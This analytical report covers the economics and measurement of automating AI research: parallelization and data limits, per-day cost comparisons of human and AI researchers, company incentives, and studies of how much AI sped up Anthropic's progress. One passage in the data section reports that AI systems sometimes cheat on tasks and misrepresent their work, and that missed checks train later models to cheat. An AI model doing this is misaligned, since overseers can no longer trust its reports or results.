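Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps them divide up work and put the results back together, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Suppose that research has been fully automated and that r is above 1. There are then three possibilities:

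- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, nothing changes and progress runs away.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still runs away, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell expects the ceiling to rise sharply when AI systems replace people, since copies of a model can share code, records and background knowledge without years of training. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to an intelligence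 explosion.

No one has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping and how far better coordination tools shift that point. A company with a lot of chips could run this experiment now. We would learn more from it about the largest workforces than from any amount of data on human researchers, who have never numbered in the tens of millions.

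### Data

AI systems have learned mostly from internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by training models on the models' own successful attempts at problems. This works even when nobody knows the answer in advance, provided a computer can recognise a correct one.

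Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts software, where nearly every stage of research can happen inside a computer, with chips and drugs, where testing requires physical processes. An AI system can repeat this cycle thousands of times in software while a biologist waits for one set of cells to grow.

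The method is less reliable where success is hard to define. A program can easily check whether a model makes fewer errors on a test, but it is harder to check whether the test measures anything important or whether a line of research will produce useful results in two years. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. If the automatic check misses this, the next model learns to cheat. The attempts also use chips that the company could have used for experiments, so making up for a shortage of data can leave it short of compute.

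One objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought examined this and other data bottlenecks and doubted that they would stop an explosion from accelerating. This seems right for AI research, because a company needs to automate only its own research at first, and it already has the records. It could then use its automated researchers to find methods that learn from less data, as people do when they learn a job from a few months of practice. The objection is stronger against the claim that AI would quickly become superhuman at everything else.

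### Which limits could prevent an explosion

A limit delays an explosion rather than prevents it if the research it slows also loosens the limit quickly enough. Training time is the clearest example, because better software shortens training runs, and even if a run always took at least a few weeks, years of progress could still happen in months. Data is probably a similar limit for AI research itself. But in medicine or robotics, where tests are physical, a lack of data could hold AI back long after it had become superhuman at improving algorithms.

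Unautomated tasks and the difficulty of dividing up work could prevent an intelligence explosion, or only limit or delay it. If people have to keep doing half of the research and nothing can make up for their slowness, progress can at most double in speed. If they have to do only a tenth, progress could become ten times faster before its speed levels off. A limit on how much work can be done in parallel would delay runaway progress if the limit rose slowly, and prevent it if the limit rose very slowly.

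A shortage of compute for experiments is the most likely of these limits to prevent a software explosion altogether. It would do so if extra thought is a poor substitute for experiments and small tests don't keep getting more informative. Even a large number of AI researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for chips, and progress would be limited by how fast factories could make chips.

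## Why automating AI research pays a firm, 2024 to 2026

To automate its research, a company only has to find, one task at a time, that AI is the better buy. A company that wants to make money will hand a task to AI in either of two cases:

- AI labour and the cost of checking it add up to less than human labour for the same result.
- The same budget produces a better model sooner if the company spends more of it on AI.

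The second case matters because an AI system that costs as much as a person may still be worth having if it works through the night.

### The cost of a day's research

A researcher who costs a company $500,000 a year in pay and benefits costs $2,000 for each of 250 working days. The $500,000 is an assumption, and the most sought-after researchers cost far more. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher-day of output. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million tokens in early 2026, according to the website Live in the Future. At that price, a researcher-day of AI output costs $7, and the company saves more than 99%.

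But those are only the tokens the model writes. An agent also has to read its instructions, the code and its own earlier work many times, which costs money too. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents wrote a median of 1.29 million tokens for each finance paper they reanalysed but used 126 million in total, or about 98 for every one they wrote. Tokens that an agent reads are much cheaper than tokens it writes, so the $14 price is too high for most of them. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, used 603 billion tokens with 100 coding agents in 30 days, at a cost of $1.3 million, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. That averages about $2.16 per million tokens of all kinds, which is a better guide. At that rate, with 98 tokens used for each one written, the AI researcher's day costs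 about $106.

Someone also has to supervise the agent. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent researched neural-network designs for about ten weeks, and a person spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and getting it moving again. At $250 an hour, an hour and a half of supervision costs $375 a day, more than three times as much as the AI. OpenAI also monitors its agents automatically, which it estimated adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, according to The Rundown AI.

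The largest cost is compute for training and experiments. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from these accounts that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The spending comes to about $9,000 per employee per working day, and more per researcher, because many employees do other jobs.

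| Cost per day | Human researcher | AI researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | $2,000 | $106 |
| Automatic monitoring | none | $21 |
| Human supervision | none | $375 |
| Compute for training and experiments | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $11,000 | about $9,500 |

The company saves 95% if it counts only labour, 75% if it adds monitoring and supervision, and 14% if it also adds compute. The last row of costs is rough because it includes some of Anthropic's own use of Claude, which counts part of the AI labour twice.

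The 14% saving would disappear if the AI researcher chose its experiments a little worse than a person and needed a sixth more compute to learn the same things, and it would double if the AI chose them better and needed a sixth less. Companies therefore have a reason to automate coding and bug-fixing first and to wait longer before letting AI decide which large experiments to run.

The saving is much larger when experiments are small. The neural-network project used about 2,400 hours of AI chip time over ten weeks. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $7,200, or about $144 per working day, and an automated researcher would save about 70% of the total cost. The project's team did not claim that their agent was cheaper than a person, though. About 90% of the ten weeks went on training and waiting for chips, so a faster researcher would hardly have shortened the project.

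The cost in this example also depends heavily on the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues allow for 50,000 to 5 million per researcher-day. At the high end, the AI labour costs about $1,060, or roughly $1,650 with monitoring and supervision, which is not much less than the person costs.

AI doesn't need to succeed every time to be worth using. Suppose a task costs h when a person does it. An AI attempt costs a, and checking the result costs c. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, and a person redoes the task whenever it fails, then the average cost of trying AI first is a + c + (1 − p) × h. This is less than h when:

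- a + c < p × h

OpenAI estimates that its agents, working alone, succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If a researcher's time costs $250 an hour, a three-hour task costs $750, so AI is worth trying if the attempt and the check together cost less than 46% of that, or $345. The attempt costs about $40, which leaves enough for more than an hour of checking. A system that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore still save money. However, this calculation assumes that the check catches every failure, and a missed bug in a months-long training run could cost far more than the few hours of work saved.

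All these token prices are what customers pay, and AI companies can run their own models for less. R&D World reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had passed 70%. By that estimate, tokens that sold for a dollar cost less than 30 cents to produce. But Anthropic told investors that demand for its models consistently exceeded its compute. When chips are scarce, the customer price is the better measure of what a company's own agents cost it, because those agents use chips that could serve paying customers.

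### Falling prices and rising use

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold annual fall. At Epoch AI's rate, the $106 of AI labour in the example would cost about $8 a year later. The total cost would barely change, because AI labour was only about 1% of it. Cheaper AI would save the company much more only if agents also needed less supervision or fewer experiments.

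Cheaper AI lets each researcher use far more of it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that across the industry the cost of compute was falling fast but usage was growing faster, so total spending kept rising. Willison (2026) notes from OpenAI's own chart that the median researcher there made almost no use of coding agents in February 2026, but used about $150 worth a day by June and about $600 by late August, at customers' prices. Simon Willison, a programmer, guesses that the steep rise began in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

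Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending was recently doubling about every month. Two more doublings would take the median researcher's spending past the $2,000 a day assumed for salary. A year at that rate would take it past $2 million a day, so the trend has to slow soon.

Higher spending per task does not seem to fully explain why AI is getting better at research. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted an AI system's successes only if they cost less than a set fraction of what a person would have cost. Even with the strictest limits, the length of the tasks that AI could do doubled about every three months. This is encouraging for a company that wants to save money, but it may overstate how affordable AI is if AI succeeds more often on tasks that happen to be cheap.

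### The size of the AI workforce

If AI labour is this cheap, a company can afford an enormous amount of it. But Chan and colleagues' estimate of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers at one developer assumes they use all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. At $14 per million tokens, OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day would be worth $140 million. A profit-maximising company would add AI researchers only until the next one was worth less than what customers would pay to use the same chips.

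Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* roughly estimates that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using the best models. An agent working around the clock covers three eight-hour shifts a day, so together they could do the work of between 100 million and 500 million people. Those agents would be spread across companies worldwide and not all of them would do research, but a workforce of millions at one company looks plausible.

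A company running 20 million AI researchers would have very little compute for experiments. If the researchers shared a compute budget the size of Anthropic's in early 2026, each would have about $2.40 a day, compared with the about $9,000 a day that Anthropic spent per human employee. The company would do better to run far fewer AI researchers and use the chips for experiments.

### Reaching a better model first

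Most of the return comes from getting a better model before rivals do. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a better model raised that by 10%, it would bring in another $560 million a month. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 66% of its revenue after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, it would keep about $370 million of the monthly increase. Its entire staff, at the assumed $500,000 a year each, would cost about $220 million a month. Getting the better model one month earlier would therefore be worth more than saving a month of all staff costs.

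The 10% is hypothetical, but customers seem to respond to model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up with a better model, Opus 5.5. People also blamed the season and Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data, so the evidence is only suggestive.

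According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic uses the phrase for a future stage in which agents could build and train models themselves. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger to their business in an S-1, so the warning doesn't prove that executives think defeat is likely. Still, it is unusual for a company to tell investors that it must automate its own research to survive.

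The advantage could also compound, because a better model helps make the next one. Chan and colleagues expect automating AI research to offer "a major competitive edge". They also think companies may automate it before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies understand best.

### What the companies say and spend

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away" (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). These goals don't commit the companies to pursuing full recursive self-improvement.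 OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get there safely, and that rapid progress towards it isn't necessarily something to pursue.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work. The tenth of its researchers with the heaviest use each ran agents costing more than $7,000 a day. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, puts the heaviest use at up to $2.5 million a year per researcher and compares the agents to factory machinery that runs several shifts. OpenAI is evidently willing to spend more on some researchers' agents than most researchers earn, but it may be wrong about the return. The Rundown AI points out that the spending figures don't show what each dollar produces, and OpenAI's researchers don't pay these bills themselves.

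Anthropic's accounts show how fast its research spending has grown.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The company's research compute grew about fivefold in a year. It also became much easier to afford, as its cost fell from slightly over 100% of revenue to about 36%. In the third quarter alone, the company's total compute spending reached $9.86 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

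These figures show that Anthropic invests heavily in better models, but not how much of the research it has automated, because a company would need a lot of compute even if people designed every experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, rather than staff. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate that share for the company yet. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

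### Whether ordinary work is worth more

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that companies would produce the most value by automating ordinary work rather than research, because ordinary work is what the economy currently pays the most for. America spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The paper also estimates that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from more equipment and buildings for workers, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

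Erdil and Barnett add that others learn from a company's research, so the company usually captures only a small part of the benefit and has less reason to use AI for research. They also think that research takes a broader range of abilities than people assume. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do needed only abstract reasoning. Others involved handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. In their view, by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it could do most other jobs too.

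Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. An AI company with such customers still has a reason to invest in its own research, because it wins them by having a good model, and research is how it gets one. A better model is also worth more as the work it does for customers becomes more valuable. In the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute, and serving customers took at most 27%.

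The point about captured benefits is also weaker for AI research than for research in general. If Anthropic's researchers cut the compute needed to serve each customer by 10%, the company benefits as soon as it installs the change. It could save about $240 million in half a year or, because demand exceeds its supply, use the same chips to serve about 11% more customers, which would have brought in as much as $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if rivals later discover the same method, the company keeps what it has already saved or earned.

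Medical scientists are also a poor guide to AI researchers, who do not have to prepare tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. They may still be right, since nobody has fully automated any kind of research, but so far companies have automated parts of AI research early. Within OpenAI, use of coding agents has grown fastest among researchers. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that laboratories will go further and assign their best people to improving abilities that help with AI research, because those gains compound. For a year or two, publicly available models would then be much worse at unrelated work than they could be.

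### How long a lead lasts

An improvement earns less if rivals copy it quickly. Epoch AI found that in October 2026, models that anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best private ones at hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less for models small enough to run on a home computer.

In the earlier example, a better model earned Anthropic an extra $370 million a month. That advantage is worth about $2.2 billion if it lasts six months, or about $740 million if rivals catch up in two. On these figures, research would look like a bad investment, because both amounts are less than the $5.93 billion Anthropic spent on research compute in half a year.

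But a company that stopped improving its model wouldn't keep its present revenue. It could lose most of its customers if they can get something as good from a cheaper competitor within months. At 66 cents in the dollar, Anthropic has about $3.7 billion a month to lose, easily enough to justify the spending. Fast copying therefore reduces the reward for each improvement but increases the loss from stopping. The companies might all be better off if they all spent less, but none gains by spending less alone. Hanson described a similar pattern in 1998, arguing that rivals racing for the same prize would compete away most of the profit.

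A company that copies a rival's model doesn't necessarily win its customers. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, even though some of their models are only months behind. Customers may stay for reliability, security or convenience, or because their governments discourage them from using foreign models. If so, a company can fall behind for a while and still keep its customers, which slightly weakens the pressure to automate as fast as possible.

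### Dependence on investors

AI companies have promised to buy far more compute than their current revenue can cover. Anthropic's commitments add up to roughly $800 billion between 2026 and 2036. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the chips. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing and investors lost interest, the company couldn't carry out its plans.

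Investors became nervous in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of American shares, fell 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the midterm election results would slow data centre construction. Shares in chip companies lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

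Yet two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its initial public offering, according to the Associated Press. In June it already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. In August, before the falls, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's finances that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. The suppliers may be more exposed. Epoch AI had found in June that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on data centres and equipment was on course to exceed the cash from their businesses by the third quarter.

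A loss of confidence would slow chip purchases more than it would slow the automation of research. Most of Anthropic's largest contracts require it to pay a minimum whether it uses the chips or not. If customers bought less, some of those chips would be idle, and using them for research would cost almost nothing extra. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026, when new security rules restricted research on its Astra model. Compute for the affected training experiments fell by more than half in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by shifting work to other models. A company short of money would also have a stronger reason to replace expensive staff. Only a collapse severe enough to bankrupt the leading companies, or force them to give up their chips, would remove the incentive altogether.

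### More demand for human researchers

Automating part of a job can make the people who do the rest more valuable. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the tasks left to people "weak links", because those tasks limit output even when machines do nearly everything else. In their model of the whole economy, automation makes growth accelerate, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

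OpenAI expects something like this in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. In September 2026 it reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully over the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once. If the agents depend on those interventions to be useful, a company with more agents may want more people to direct them.

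Whether a company that automates research hires more people depends on how much research it wants to do. Suppose agents take over three-quarters of each researcher's work, so that one person can direct four times as many experiments. The company then needs only a quarter of its researchers to run the same number of experiments, but all of them to run four times as many. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so about one year's growth would cover the extra experiments. Steady or rising employment at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that it isn't automating research.

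Hiring more people could also strengthen the incentive to automate. If human judgement delays research worth billions of dollars, the company has a strong reason to save its researchers' time, and automating another of their tasks is one way to do that.

### Profit and runaway progress

The 14% saving in the example holds whether software quality is about to double every month or has almost stopped improving. A company can profit from full automation even when r is far below 1 and progress is fading, as long as the AI researchers do the same work for less money. The incentive is therefore a good reason to expect companies to automate AI research task by task, wherever AI is good enough and its mistakes are easy to catch, but it isn't evidence about r.

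The profit motive could still strengthen whichever trend is already under way, because companies choose how to divide their chips between research and customers. A company has a reason to move chips to research if each round of research makes the next more productive, which speeds up progress further, and to move them back if each round achieves less than the last. Epoch AI expects research to run short of experiments. It notes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

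Saving money is also a poor reason to automate the last tasks, such as deciding what kind of model to build. Employing a hundred people to make those decisions, at $500,000 each, would cost $50 million a year. That is about an eighth of 1% of what Anthropic was spending on compute by the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. A company would have a strong commercial reason to replace them only if AI made better decisions, or if waiting for people to decide slowed its research enough for a rival to get ahead.

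## The measured effect on the pace of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

A company can save money on every research task it gives to AI without its models improving any faster. AI might make one task much quicker but raise a researcher's total output only a little, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. Researchers might also get far more done without speeding up progress much, because they still have to wait for experiments. Several groups tried to measure these effects in 2025 and 2026, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from measuring different ones.

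### Trials with programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

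The slowdown is poor evidence about AI research at the end of 2026, because the models were much weaker and the programmers knew their own projects so well that AI could add little. The programmers estimated that they had worked at 1.25 times their normal speed, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. This error is still relevant because most later evidence on researchers' productivity is self-reported.

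METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but had trouble getting reliable data. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. In February, METR (2026) called the data very weak evidence about the size of any change, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part rather than work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have missed the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. The refusals are some evidence for this, though programmers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

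### Code and opinions at Anthropic

AI companies have better data on their own research, but they choose what to collect and publish. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents and answer options and was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

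In June, Favaro and Clark published objective figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it measured the quantity of code and not its quality.

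Anthropic also reported a March poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Some of the extra code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. This doesn't mean Anthropic gained four years of research, because if the fixes had been worth that much of an engineer's time, the company would probably have assigned someone to make them already.

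### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 how much more research an eightfold increase in code might represent. He was giving his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. His simplest formula is:

- U = M^β

Here U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa assumes that β was about half and that AI helps only with coding. Output then increases by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

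This formula assumes that coding can replace other research work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried other values of σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else a researcher does. In every row of the table, researchers produce eight times as much code.

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
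| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The last column hardly changes because researchers move their time to where it is most useful. If other work limits their progress, they spend less time coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough if extra code can replace other work, because they then spend most of their day coding. Kwa also shows that if other work were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would never have written more than twice as much code.

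The calculation assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and the two adjustments together reduce the gain in output to around twofold. Some code also adds very little. For example, people at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other, which nobody would have written by hand.

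A commenter on Kwa's note described a related problem. The commenter's team can now test more product ideas, but it finds good ones about as often as before. If AI research works the same way, much of the extra code goes into finding out that ideas don't work.

Kwa's own central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Even that wouldn't make progress 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

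- pace of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With the same compute, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive. So an eightfold increase in code is consistent with Anthropic's April statement about Mythos Preview that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace. The exponents are guesses, though, and a higher exponent for compute would make the gain smaller.

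### The September figures

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of work done with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% to 26%. This measures automation better than the share of code that AI writes, because an engineer who tells Claude what to type at every step still has to be there all day. The other 74% of the work still needed closer supervision.

According to OpenAI's figures from the same month, described in the section on costs, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. If each of those days were worth as much as a person's, research labour would have roughly quadrupled and, by Greenblatt's rule, progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. That estimate is probably too high, because the rule applies to people who each work faster, and extra workers usually add less. Agents also needed help with more than half of the longest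 tasks they completed, which left the people helping them less time for their own research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's study of research at Anthropic, which measured the pace of progress directly. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and used internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

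METR had the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the dates when most staff could start using them, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it didn't try the models itself. The dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before it is released to the public, even if it never is.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

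The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to each other, and the estimate then ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change in pace, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Chalmers and Thorstad met the same difficulty in measuring intelligence in general, because progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

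The estimate also depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. These models also made it more plausible that the trend had changed for good and that Anthropic hadn't just had one unusually large improvement. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, Bot Mutiny reports.

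Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They relied on internal evidence as well as the index. Some of the team disagreed with the conclusion. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which counts somewhat in favour of the finding. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

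### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so something else must have sped up progress. But Anthropic's compute was still growing very quickly, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a company stopped adding chips.

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit to AI. If 80% is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would need to be a little over 2.5 times as productive for that, which is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Kwa's figure is for an earlier quarter and both calculations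 use the same uncertain rule.

Staff gave a far higher number. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Under Greenblatt's rule, a twelvefold gain in productivity would make research almost four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

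The interviews help explain the gap. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of 12 may honestly report a twelvefold gain, but the experiment still takes as long to run, and the ideas people used to skip were probably less promising. Researchers told METR that AI was mainly assisting them, though they saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

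### Limits of the assessment

METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This only slightly weakens the case that experiments will soon hold research back, because METR said it wasn't confident and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Compute could also become a bottleneck once millions of AI researchers are competing for the same chips, even if it isn't one while people choose most of the experiments.

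METR said its estimate might be too high because the index uses tasks that are easy to check, because Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, or because other causes played a larger part. It said the estimate might also be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, because automating more tasks could speed progress up again, or because models had sometimes become more useful in practice than their scores suggested.

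Outsiders can't judge most of this for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and before METR published it, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but said in the statement published by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a sign that Anthropic thinks the speed-up comes from methods others could copy.

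METR's comparison of two versions of an earlier Anthropic report shows why outside access matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have passed two, Brinsa reports. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. "Not yet by a factor of two" is true of 1.97, but most readers would assume a lower number.

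The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met its acceleration threshold, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with excellent information, and it doesn't independently confirm that progress had doubled.

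### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities kept rising steadily. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

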